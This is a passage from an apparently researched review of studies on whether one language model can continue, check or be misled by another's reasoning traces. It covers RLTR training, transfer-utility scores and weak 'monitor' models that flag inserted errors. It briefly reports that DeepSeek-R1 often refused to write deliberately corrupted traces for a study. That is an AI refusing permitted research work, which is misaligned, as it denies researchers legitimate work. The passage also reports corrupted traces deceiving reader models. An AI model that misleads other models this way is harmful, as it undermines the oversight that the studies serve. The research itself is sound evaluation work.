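- The two series are related, since DeepSeek built its R1 models of these sizes on older Qwen models.
- The Qwen3 readers were much better at the questions to begin with. Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by more than 40 percentage points when each worked alone, which could explain why Qwen readers did better with the other series' traces.
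- Qwen3-32B shortened the traces before the readers saw them, so much of what the readers received was Qwen's wording.

The shortening also introduces answer leakage. With a limit of 64 tokens, the method keeps the conclusion and the most important evidence, and readers averaged 52%, compared with 37% when they were given only the first 64 tokens of the original trace. *CoT-X* credits the difference to better selection of reasoning, but the conclusion it keeps will often contain the answer, which the opening of a long trace usually won't. The comparison does show that a short summary helps a cheaper model, which was the purpose of the work.

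Li and Goyal's results give another reason to doubt that family matters much. Qwen3-1.7B was trained partly on outputs from Qwen3-235B, but prefixes from Qwen3-235B helped it no more than those from other models. Family also didn't seem to matter for forced answers on AIME, where readers from three developers had almost the same curve. A shared family may give a modest advantage, but none of these studies cleanly separates its effect from those of the reader's ability and the quality of the traces.

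### Controls for a sound transfer test

Four controls would remove most of these ambiguities:

1. *A baseline without the prefix.* The reader should attempt each problem alone, as many times as it attempts it with a prefix and with the same total number of tokens. Bachmann and colleagues subtract the prefix's length from the reader's limit, so a longer prefix doesn't buy extra room to think. A second baseline could use a prefix of equal length from another problem, to measure the effect of merely having some text there.
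2. *Leakage removal.* Researchers should exclude prefixes that contain the correct answer or report them separately. A search for the exact number works for AIME, with some false alarms, while a grid requires a count of the entries already visible. Even "33 + 20 − 6" contains no 47 but leaves almost nothing to do, so it helps to report how much of the derivation remained. Some measures of a trace's usefulness to weaker readers include their own check for early answers.
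3. *Several readers from different families.* They should differ in ability as well as origin, and each should first show that it can continue good reasoning and recover from bad. Otherwise a failure may reflect the reader. The same concern applies to the single reader that Lee and colleagues used in training.
4. *Prefixes from wrong traces.* These help to separate readers that follow the steps from readers that solve the problem themselves. The percentages for first successes in *Reasoning that Travels* include only runs in which the writer was right, so they can't show this difference.

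The fourth control works best with a deliberate edit that implies one particular wrong answer, because models can also make the same mistake independently. Researchers could then calculate

following rate = P(implied answer | edited prefix) − P(implied answer | original prefix)

Suppose a reader of the counting trace answers 48 in 2% of attempts before 20 is changed to 21, and in 60% after. Its rate of following the change is the difference, 58 percentage points. Someone also needs to check the continuations for explicit corrections, as in tests on the writer.

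The first two controls also change which cases remain. Removing problems the reader can solve alone leaves harder ones, and removing prefixes with visible answers leaves mostly prefixes cut early in the trace. Li and Goyal's low scores show what can happen when the remaining problems are far beyond the reader. A study should therefore report how many cases it removed at each stage and give results by the reader's unaided success rate, so that a problem the reader solves in three of eight attempts doesn't count the same as one it never solves.

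## Whether transferable traces are easier to read and check

Even with all these controls, a transfer test shows only that one model can use another's trace. Researchers who favour the test usually also expect transferable traces to be easier for people to understand and for weaker models to check for mistakes. Pal and colleagues compared transfer with people's ratings of traces, and Roytburg and colleagues compared it with how well small models spot errors.

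### How much a shared trace makes models agree

Pal and colleagues gave the same traces to five reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, after OpenAI's o4-mini had deleted every sentence that stated an answer. They then counted how often pairs of models reached the same answer. They used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value calculated from a patient's notes, and 100 from Instruction Induction, which shows five inputs with their outputs and asks for the rule that connects them, such as "find the shortest item and count its characters".

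Pairs of models agreed on 25% of the medical questions with an empty trace and 66% with a shared trace. On Instruction Induction, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The smaller rise may be partly due to the scoring, which gives credit for similar wording and so makes agreement higher to begin with.

Deleting the stated answers mainly affected the smallest reader, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model. With traces from the three strongest writers, its accuracy on the medical questions fell from 38–41% to 26–34%. For the other four readers, the difference was at most 6 percentage points, so they seem to have relied little on copying a stated answer.

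The readers also followed bad traces. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical questions right with an empty trace, but only 24% with a trace from the NVIDIA model. Average accuracy never rose above 41% with any kind of trace, so pairs of readers can't have agreed on the right answer more often than that. At least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must therefore have been on wrong answers.

For comparison, when each model answered once from its most likely trace and once from a randomly sampled one, the two answers matched between 20% and about 50% of the time. Different models given the same trace could therefore agree more often than one model given two of its own traces. This is good evidence that a trace influences the answer of whichever model reads it, but not that it leads the model to a correct answer.

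### When agreement rises without accuracy

Pal and colleagues tried to raise agreement further by having several models write a trace together. At each step, two generator models propose three continuations each, of up to 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, picks the continuation that surprises it least, as measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the i-th of the n tokens. If it gives every token of "There are 33 multiples of 3" a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token of "moss tern" a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, so the private shorthand loses. The winning text joins the trace, and the generators continue from there until one of them ends the reasoning or the trace reaches its length limit.

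Ensembling is meant to filter out the quirks of any one model. The ensembled traces produced the highest agreement but barely improved accuracy. On the medical questions, readers averaged 38–40% with them and 37–39% with traces from the three strongest single writers. An unsurprising sentence can still be wrong. For example, "33 + 20 = 53" may also have a low perplexity if forgetting to subtract the overlap is a common mistake.

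Reinforcement learning gave a clearer case. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with rewards for correct answers, then gave the models' traces from before and after training to the same five readers. The table gives percentages.

| Trace | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | – | 29 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11 | 30 | 11 |
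| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18 | 29 | 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 45 | 44 | 46 |

Training improved all three figures for Llama. For the DeepSeek model, it more than tripled the readers' agreement, but their accuracy stayed at the level expected with no trace. Part of the rise in agreement was a recovery, because the untrained model's traces had made readers agree less than they did with no trace. The rest looks like readers converging on the same wrong answers. Measuring only agreement would have made this look like a large improvement.

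### What people thought of the traces

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare took part in the human study, which used ten MedCalc-Bench problems and traces from four set-ups: GPT-OSS-20B alone, DAPO-Qwen-32B alone, and two ensembles. Each participant saw five examples and rated from 1 to 5 how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable.

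GPT-OSS-20B's traces got the lowest average for clarity. The others scored higher by the following amounts:

| Set-up | Clarity compared with GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|
| QwQ and GPT-OSS propose, DAPO chooses | +0.31 |
| DAPO alone | +1.16 |
| QwQ and DAPO propose, GPT-OSS chooses | +1.58 |

Set-ups that made models agree more also tended to get better ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. On their project page, Pal and colleagues say this suggests that explanations that generalise across models are also "more convincing and understandable to human users".

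The paper's own wording is more careful, since the comparison rests on only four set-ups. Two random rankings of four things match perfectly one time in 24. The set-ups also overlap. GPT-OSS-20B supplied some or all of the proposed sentences in the two that people liked least, and DAPO did so in the two they liked most, so people may simply have preferred DAPO's style. GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have made its traces terse.

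A larger problem is that the participants judged how clear the traces seemed but did not use them to do the task. Pal and colleagues explain that many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do it. Confidence in an explanation is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and people can be confident in a wrong explanation. The prover-verifier experiments used a better test by having people judge whether solutions were correct, but the models were trained to produce solutions that a verifier would accept, not ones that would transfer.

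Bhambri and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that people may struggle with traces that weaker models use well. The evidence that transferable traces help people is limited to a small positive association between agreement and perceived clarity. Studies have yet to show that people find more mistakes in traces that transfer well, or learn more from them.

### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues study weaker models as readers in their own right, because developers may use cheap models to oversee expensive ones. They had twelve reasoning models attempt 7,033 problems: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from American law school admission tests (LSAT). They cut the traces after every third sentence and had Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B continue from each cut for up to 1,024 tokens. If a reader still gave no answer, they made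 it give one.

They then sorted the cuts into 50 bins, from the first 2% of the trace to the whole of it, and computed two scores from the curve μ described earlier:

first-order transfer utility = (1/50) · Σ μ(x)
second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) · ln h(x) ÷ ln 50

Here μ(x) is the readers' average accuracy in bin x. Among traces on which a reader eventually succeeds, h(x) is the share on which it first succeeds in bin x. Dividing by ln 50 keeps the second-order score between 0 and 1. If half of the first successes fall in one bin and half in another, the score is ln 2 ÷ ln 50, or about 0.18.

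The table shows eight of the twelve writers. The last two columns give first-order utility on MATH, for all prefixes and for those in which a detector found no correct answer.

| Writer | Accuracy, all tasks (%) | First-order rank | Second-order rank | MATH, all prefixes | MATH, no answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
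| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked high partly because its traces state answers early. Without the prefixes that contained the answer, it fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B came last on both benchmarks with those prefixes removed, so answer leakage in other models' traces doesn't explain its low rank.

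Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether high utility only means that a trace is easy to copy. Readers reached the right answer more often from the wrong traces of high-utility writers than from the wrong traces of other writers, whereas ease of copying alone should have made the high-utility writers' wrong traces the most misleading. Wrong traces still lowered first-order utility by about 33 percentage points on average.

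The negative correlation between accuracy and first-order utility (−0.39) is weaker evidence than its narrow 95% confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) suggests. The interval accounts for chance in which traces were sampled, but not in which twelve models were tested. The correlation also covers 36 combinations of model and task, so some of it may reflect differences between tasks. If each model is counted once, using its overall accuracy and first-order rank, the correlation is only about −0.17. With twelve models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

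First-order utility depends more on trace length than on accuracy, and its correlation with length is 0.68. On MATH, the ranking after controlling for length correlates at only 0.41 with the original ranking. This need not be a flaw, since a model that spells out every step will produce longer traces. But OpenReasoning-32B averages 5,716 tokens per trace and Gemma-3-12B averages 686, and a person may well prefer the shorter traces.

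Second-order utility correlates with length at −0.91, so in practice it is nearly a measure of brevity. The sampling may partly explain this. In a long trace, the first cut falls in the first 2%, so every problem the reader can nearly solve alone counts as a success in the same bin.

The first-order ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of reader. Llama-3.3-70B solves far more problems alone than the two small readers do, yet on a sample of MATH problems it ranked the writers almost the same way as Phi-3-Mini did (correlation 0.92). Among correct traces, scores from common reward models were almost unrelated to first-order utility, so developers who select text with these models would not be selecting for transfer.

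### Can a weak model find the mistakes?

Continuing a trace and checking it are different tasks, so Roytburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment on checking. A small model, the monitor, reads a problem and a complete trace and classifies the reasoning as fully correct or not. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most of the models that wrote traces got wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rest by inserting a subtle error into a correct trace and carrying it through to the answer. In the example it received, two oranges at $3 each cost $5 instead of $6, so the bill comes to $13 instead of $14.

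Two measures describe the monitor's performance:

precision = wrong traces flagged ÷ all traces flagged
recall = wrong traces flagged ÷ all wrong traces

If 60 traces are wrong and a monitor flags 50 traces, 45 of them wrong, its precision is 90% (45 of 50) and its recall is 75% (45 of 60). The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with first-order utility across eleven writers when Phi-3-Mini was the monitor.

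| Task and source of errors | Precision | Precision, controlling for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH, natural | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT, inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

The mathematics results are the best evidence that transferable traces are easier to check. Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the MATH problems by itself, but it distinguished correct traces from ones with inserted errors with about 86% accuracy, weighting the two groups equally. When the errors occurred naturally, it caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

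The correlation of 0.90 compares ranks, so it doesn't measure how much precision differed between writers. Precision with inserted errors was between 86% and 100% for every writer, so the practical difference was modest. The benefit also depended on whether the monitor could check the steps. For Llama-3.2-1B, precision on MATH rose with utility too, but recall on inserted errors fell (correlation −0.75), and its judgments of those traces were worse than guessing.

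On LSAT puzzles with inserted errors, higher utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more mistakes found. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a clear trace stops the monitor from flagging good reasoning but doesn't enable it to find every flaw in bad reasoning.

On GPQA, no relationship with utility remained after controlling for length. All three monitors performed close to chance, with 51–57% accuracy when correct and incorrect traces count equally. This is probably because science questions depend on facts. A monitor can recompute 33 + 20 − 6 from the trace, but if the trace gives a wrong value for a physical constant, the monitor can catch the error only if it already has the correct value. A model that only has to continue the trace can use a stated fact without checking it. Traces can therefore transfer well even when a monitor misses their errors. Kimi-K2-Thinking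 ranked second for utility on GPQA, but Phi-3-Mini flagged none of the natural errors in its traces. Phi-3-Mini flagged 35% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, which ranked seventh.

Even on MATH, these are correlations among eleven models that differ in size, developer, training and writing style. Any of these differences could make a trace both easier to continue and easier to check. The comparisons also span three tasks, three monitors and two kinds of error, so a few strong correlations could arise by chance. Roytburg and colleagues say they haven't shown that raising transfer utility would improve monitoring. A more direct test would be to take one correct solution, write versions with and without the intermediate steps, insert the same error into each, and see whether including the steps improves both continuation and checking. The prover-verifier experiments improved checking by training the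 writer, but they rewarded the verifier's approval directly.

### Readers that follow without checking

A model that receives another's trace in ordinary use may have no instruction to look for errors. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, studied this situation with four writers and seven readers. The revised version of the paper reports three scores:

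- *Verifiability*: how often the reader reaches the writer's conclusion. Despite the name, this is the sameness measure from earlier and involves no checking.
- *Correctability*: of the questions that the reader gets wrong alone, the share that it gets right with the trace.
- *Deceptiveness*: of the questions that the reader gets right alone, the share on which a deliberately corrupted trace leads it to abandon its answer.

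The table gives averages over all 28 pairs of models, in percent.

| Task | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 96.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 96.0 | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| ARC (school science) | 81.9 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| CQA (common sense) | 80.5 | 74.0 | 29.9 |

Most of the readers get most GSM8K questions wrong without a trace, so the high verifiability there must come largely from the traces. But corrupted traces did the most damage on the same tasks where readers followed good traces most reliably. On GSM8K, corrupted traces made readers miss about half of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

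The average understates how persuasive a corrupted trace can be, because DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write one and supplied a correct trace instead. Greater size didn't protect the readers, since Phi4-14B resisted best on all four tasks, ahead of Llama3.1-70B, which is five times as large. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a developer can't predict from a model's accuracy how it will affect other models or be affected by them. Four writers are too few to measure any relationship with accuracy, but the results show that measuring accuracy can't replace testing the writer and reader together.

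These readers did worse with bad traces than the monitoring experiment might suggest. In that experiment, Phi-3-Mini caught 70–88% of the inserted mathematics errors, depending on the writer. The comparison is rough because the models and errors were different, but the instructions probably matter. Phi-3-Mini had to look for mistakes, whereas a model that has to produce an answer can go along with the text. A transferable trace seems to make checking easier for weaker models when they can redo the steps themselves and have been told to do so. Otherwise, its clarity may make them easier to mislead.

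## Whether training for transfer improves generalisation

Pal, Roytburg, Aggarwal and their colleagues measured how well existing traces transfer. Lee and colleagues trained a model to write traces that another model can finish, and claim that this makes its reasoning "stable, interpretable, and genuinely generalizable". Their results are directly relevant to whether transferable reasoning generalises better. Better generalisation can mean higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem, more agreement among one model's samples, or more agreement across models.

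### How RLTR works

The method is called Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward, or RLTR. It adds a reader to ordinary RLVR. In the main experiment the writer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative whose weights stay frozen. Each training problem goes through five steps:

1. The writer produces eight full solutions.
2. A program checks each final answer.
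3. The training program cuts each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. The reader receives the problem and the text before the cut, and writes one continuation.
4. The program checks the reader's answer against the answer key.
5. The update compares the eight rewards and makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely.

The reward is

R = 0.1 · R_ans + 1.0 · R_trans + R_fmt

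where R_trans is 1 if the reader's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms score the writer's answer and format as in ordinary RLVR. The reader's continuation only supplies a score, and the writer never trains on its text.

With these weights, the reader's success counts ten times as much as the writer's own. Suppose the writer produced only four solutions, all well formed, one for each combination of outcomes. The last column gives each solution's advantage within the group.

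| Writer's answer | Reader's answer | Reward without format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.0 | −1.09 |

The update makes the second solution less likely although its answer is right, and the third more likely although its answer is wrong. This can be sensible, because a writer that correctly finds 33, 20 and 6 in the counting problem but gets the sum wrong has still written a good prefix. But each solution gets only one cut and one continuation, so a good prefix can go unrewarded because the reader made a mistake.

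Lee and colleagues trained on 3,000 of the harder problems from the MATH training set. They trained their comparison model with ordinary RLVR, using the same starting point and the same problems.

### Results against ordinary RLVR

RLTR beat RLVR on every benchmark. The table gives percentages, with Maj@16 in place of Maj@64 for GPQA.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: untrained | RLVR | RLTR | Maj@64: untrained | RLVR | RLTR |
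|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (same source as the training data) | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

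RLTR's lead in accuracy was 0.8 points on MATH-500 and larger on three of the other four benchmarks, as one would expect if RLTR generalised better to unfamiliar problems.

Some of these leads rest on very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Lee and colleagues repeated the sampling three times, so 21.1% is 19 correct majority votes out of 90 and 18.9% is 17. On MATH-500, the two-point lead in Maj@64 is ten problems. That lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the number of problems that just one of the two models got right was about 26 or fewer. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so its 2.6-point lead in accuracy is harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

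Repeated sampling doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated, and Lee and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also give two different MATH-500 accuracies for RLVR, the comparison model, with 76.2% in the main results and 76.8% in a later comparison of reward weights. RLTR's lead over the second figure is 0.2 points.

The gain in speed looks larger. RLTR reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 training steps, while RLVR took 100. Running the reader adds about 7% to the computation per step, so RLVR needed 2.3 times as much computation. This ratio is sensitive to small errors in accuracy, though, because RLVR gained only 1.7 points between steps 40 and 100. An error of half a point in either model's accuracy would change the number of steps RLVR needed by nearly 20.

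### Why majority voting can get worse while accuracy improves

Lee and colleagues motivate RLTR partly by a weakness in RLVR, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.2 points but lowered Maj@64 by 0.4. They link this result to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether RLVR teaches models anything new.

Yue and colleagues used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. They chose it over Maj@K because a majority vote can miss a correct answer that the model gives only rarely. Models with RLVR training did better when k was small, but the untrained models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since the researchers found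 at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the untrained model solved less than 5% of the time.

They argue that RLVR concentrates a model's samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved. In another run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The trained model still trailed the base model when the researchers raised its sampling temperature to restore variety, so less varied output explains only part of the loss.

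Concentration can lower Maj@K too. A large vote depends only on which answer is most common for each problem, as in this made-up example:

| Problem | Correct before | Leading wrong answer before | Correct after | Leading wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 98% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 25% | 70% |

Average accuracy rises from 50% to 61.5%, but a vote among many samples now gets one problem right instead of two. This could happen if the model learned to add counts on problems without an overlap, then did the same on problem B, which has one. Pass@64 would hardly change, since 64 attempts at B would almost certainly include a correct one.

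Reinforcement learning often raises Maj@K, and RLVR lowers it only in some cases. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the group-comparison algorithm that RLTR uses, reports that training improved Maj@K but not pass@K on GSM8K and MATH. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, RLVR slightly lowered Maj@64 on MATH-500 and GSM8K but raised it on AIME and AMC, and it raised Maj@16 on GPQA.

RLTR seems to preserve coverage better than RLVR. On MATH-500, pass@64 was 95.2% for the untrained model, 92.2% after RLVR and 95.0% after RLTR. But a method can protect coverage without producing text that another model could continue. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains a model to reason in weighted blends of tokens instead of single tokens. On AIME 2024, it reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding for ordinary training, but the model trained with its own method outperformed both the untrained model and the ordinarily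 trained one from k = 16 to k = 1,024.

### Changing the reader and the writer

If RLTR works by rewarding reasoning that works for more than one model, a reader from another model family should provide at least as good a training signal as one from the writer's own family. Lee and colleagues tried three readers, and also a writer from Meta's Llama family. The table shows their results on MATH-500.

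| Writer | Training | Accuracy | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLTR, Qwen2.5-3B reader | 77.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLTR, Qwen2.5-1.5B reader | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLTR, Llama-3.2-3B reader | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 24.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLVR | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLTR, Llama-3.2-3B reader | 45.0 | 63.4 |

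The Qwen writer was less accurate when trained with the Llama reader than with RLVR, and its Maj@64 was no better, though its Maj@16 was one point higher, at 81.2%. The Llama reader may have given a noisier reward because it was worse at mathematics, although the smallest Qwen reader, with half as many parameters as the Llama reader, gave better results on both measures in the table. Every clear gain in Maj@64 came with a reader from the writer's own model family, which suggests that the reward partly depends on habits shared within a family.

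The Llama writer scored 3.6 points higher than RLVR in Maj@64 but 5 points lower in accuracy. These two measures of generalisation usually rise together, but here the most common answer among 64 samples was right for more problems, while any single sample was less likely to be right. That trade might suit someone who can draw 64 samples per question, but a user who asks once would get more wrong answers.

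Lee and colleagues report a gain of "+3.6%p" in Maj@64 on MATH-500 in their abstract and on their Microsoft Research page, but the gain in the main experiment is 2.0 points. The 3.6 figure matches the Llama writer's gain in Maj@64 and the Qwen writer's gain in Maj@16 (from 80.2% to 83.8%), so they may have copied it from the wrong model or column.

The RLTR experiments test agreement across models less than the title's emphasis on transfer would suggest. RLTR's traces were easier to continue than RLVR's at every cut from 10% to 90%, but the model continuing them was Qwen2.5-3B, which had also provided the reward. The trained model could have learned to produce traces that suit Qwen2.5-3B in particular. During training, transferability and Maj@64 rose together under RLTR, and both fell late in training under RLVR. This fits the claim that transferable reasoning is more consistent, but the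 two measures could also have moved together because training changes both.

The word "interpretable" has the least support. Lee and colleagues measure neither how easily people can read the traces nor whether the model that wrote them relied on them. Their appendix compares one pair of solutions to the same problem. The task is to express the double sum of 1/(j + k)³ in terms of p, the sum of 1/k², and q, the sum of 1/k³. Both models substitute n for j + k, notice that each n occurs n − 1 times, and reach p − q. Lee and colleagues say that the RLVR solution contains a clear inconsistency. Its most visible slip is a line that returns to (j + k)³ after switching to n, which is untidy, but (j + k)³ and n³ are equal. A capable reader could probably finish either solution.

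### When the prefix contains the answer

The cut is a share of the whole response, including the final answer, and nothing in the reward excludes prefixes that already state the result. If the answer first appears s% of the way through, with s between 30 and 90, then

share of cuts that include the answer = (90 − s) ÷ 60

An answer that first appears 70% of the way through the reasoning is visible in a third of the cuts, compared with three quarters for one that first appears at 45%.

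This rewards the writer for stating answers early. Suppose the reader succeeds on 60% of prefixes without the answer and on 95% of those with it. Moving the answer from 70% to 45% of the way through the response raises the expected transfer reward from 0.72 to 0.86. That increase is larger than the 0.1 reward for a correct answer, and it doesn't require better reasoning. The writer can even get it without reaching the answer sooner, by adding 556 words of checking to the end of a 1,000-word response that states the answer after 700 words.

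Stating an answer early raises the transfer reward only if the answer is usually right, because a second model that copied a wrong answer would also be wrong. Leakage would therefore turn the transfer reward into a second reward for correctness, making RLTR closer to RLVR with a noisier score than to training a model to reason clearly.

The results at early cuts suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation. RLTR's traces had a larger advantage when the reader was given only the first 10–30%, where a worked solution seldom contains its answer. But a writer that had learned to state the answer first would also do well there. Lee and colleagues could settle this by reporting where answers first appear before and after training, as *Reasoning that Travels* does for models that had no transfer training.

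### Denser rewards and other explanations

RLTR may also learn faster for a reason unrelated to clarity. When all eight solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, RLVR gives them equal rewards and the writer learns nothing from them. If the writer is right 95% of the time, all eight are right in 66% of cases. If a reader succeeds on 80% of the prefixes, all eight get the same score in only about 17% of cases. Some of this extra variation reflects which prefixes were better, and some is due to chance in the reader's answers.

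A second model isn't necessary for this benefit. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the potential, which is how often the writer itself succeeds from a given prefix, as a partial reward. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) starts new attempts from chosen points in the middle of a model's own traces. On two sets of questions that require looking up several documents, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as follows:

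| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 39.0 | 36.3 |
| New attempts from random points | 42.4 | 43.7 |
| New attempts from chosen points | 45.1 | 43.9 |

The comparison with RLTR is loose because the task is different and this model learns from the new attempts themselves. But the result shows that continuing from the middle of a trace can improve training when the same model writes and continues the trace.

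The reward weights raise another possibility. Lee and colleagues tried several combinations with the Qwen writer on MATH-500:

| Weight on the answer | Weight on transfer | Accuracy | Maj@16 | Maj@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 92.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 75.8 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 92.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 95.0 |

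Weighting the transfer reward and the reward for the writer's own answer equally improved Maj@16 by three points but left Maj@64 slightly below RLVR's. The gains in Maj@64 and coverage appeared only when the reward for the writer's own answer had a small weight. The transfer reward may have to dominate to produce these gains. Alternatively, weakening the reward for the writer's own answer may have stopped the writer's samples from concentrating, in which case another noisy bonus might have had the same effect.

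Four controls would separate these explanations:

- *A copy of the writer as reader.* A frozen copy of the untrained writer finishes the prefixes. If the gains remain, they come from the denser reward and not from having to suit a different model.
- *No visible answers.* Every cut falls before the answer first appears. If the gains vanish, early answers were responsible.
- *Shuffled transfer scores.* Each solution receives the transfer score of another solution to the same problem. This keeps the amount of noise and the small weight on the answer, but removes the information about which prefix helped.
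- *Unseen readers.* Models from several other families finish the trained writer's traces. If only Qwen readers benefit, the writer has learned what suits Qwen models.

Tandem training (Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a related method, though not a replication. It improved handoffs to a weaker partner but did not make the stronger model better at mathematics when it worked alone.

### Fluent traces on shifted problems

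Qwen2.5 may well have been trained on some form of the "out-of-distribution" mathematics problems before Lee and colleagues began their training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained their models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters to control what the training data contained.

There are two basic operations. Rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace shows the string after the first one. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on problems at different distances from the training data:

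| Test problems | Trace and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| A new combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A combination with one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| A combination with only unfamiliar operations | 0% |

Models trained on every combination except shifting twice wrote the correct trace for that combination every time, but almost never the correct answer. Given APPLE, such a model would write PPLEA and then fail to give the answer, PLEAP. A second model that knew how to shift could finish from PPLEA, so the trace would receive the full transfer reward even though the model that wrote it had not generalised.

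The reverse also happened when models that had learned one order of rotating and shifting were asked for the other. They always gave the right answer, but with the wrong trace. The order doesn't affect the result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

Changes in length and wording also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle strings of three or five letters, and often added or removed letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the puzzles.

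*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* concludes that traces reproduce patterns from the training data and that what looks like reasoning can be a mirage. The evidence is strong for the letter puzzles it tested, but the general conclusion goes further than the experiments. A model that has only seen a few operations on letters has had little chance to learn what an operation is. Adding unfamiliar examples equal to about 0.015% of the data was enough for the models to generalise quickly, which suggests they had learned something reusable.

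Their mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks. If errors run from 0 to 1 and Δ is the distance between the training and test problems, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, their theorem is roughly

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

This limits how bad performance can be when Δ is small. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. An upper limit can't show that a model will fail on distant problems.

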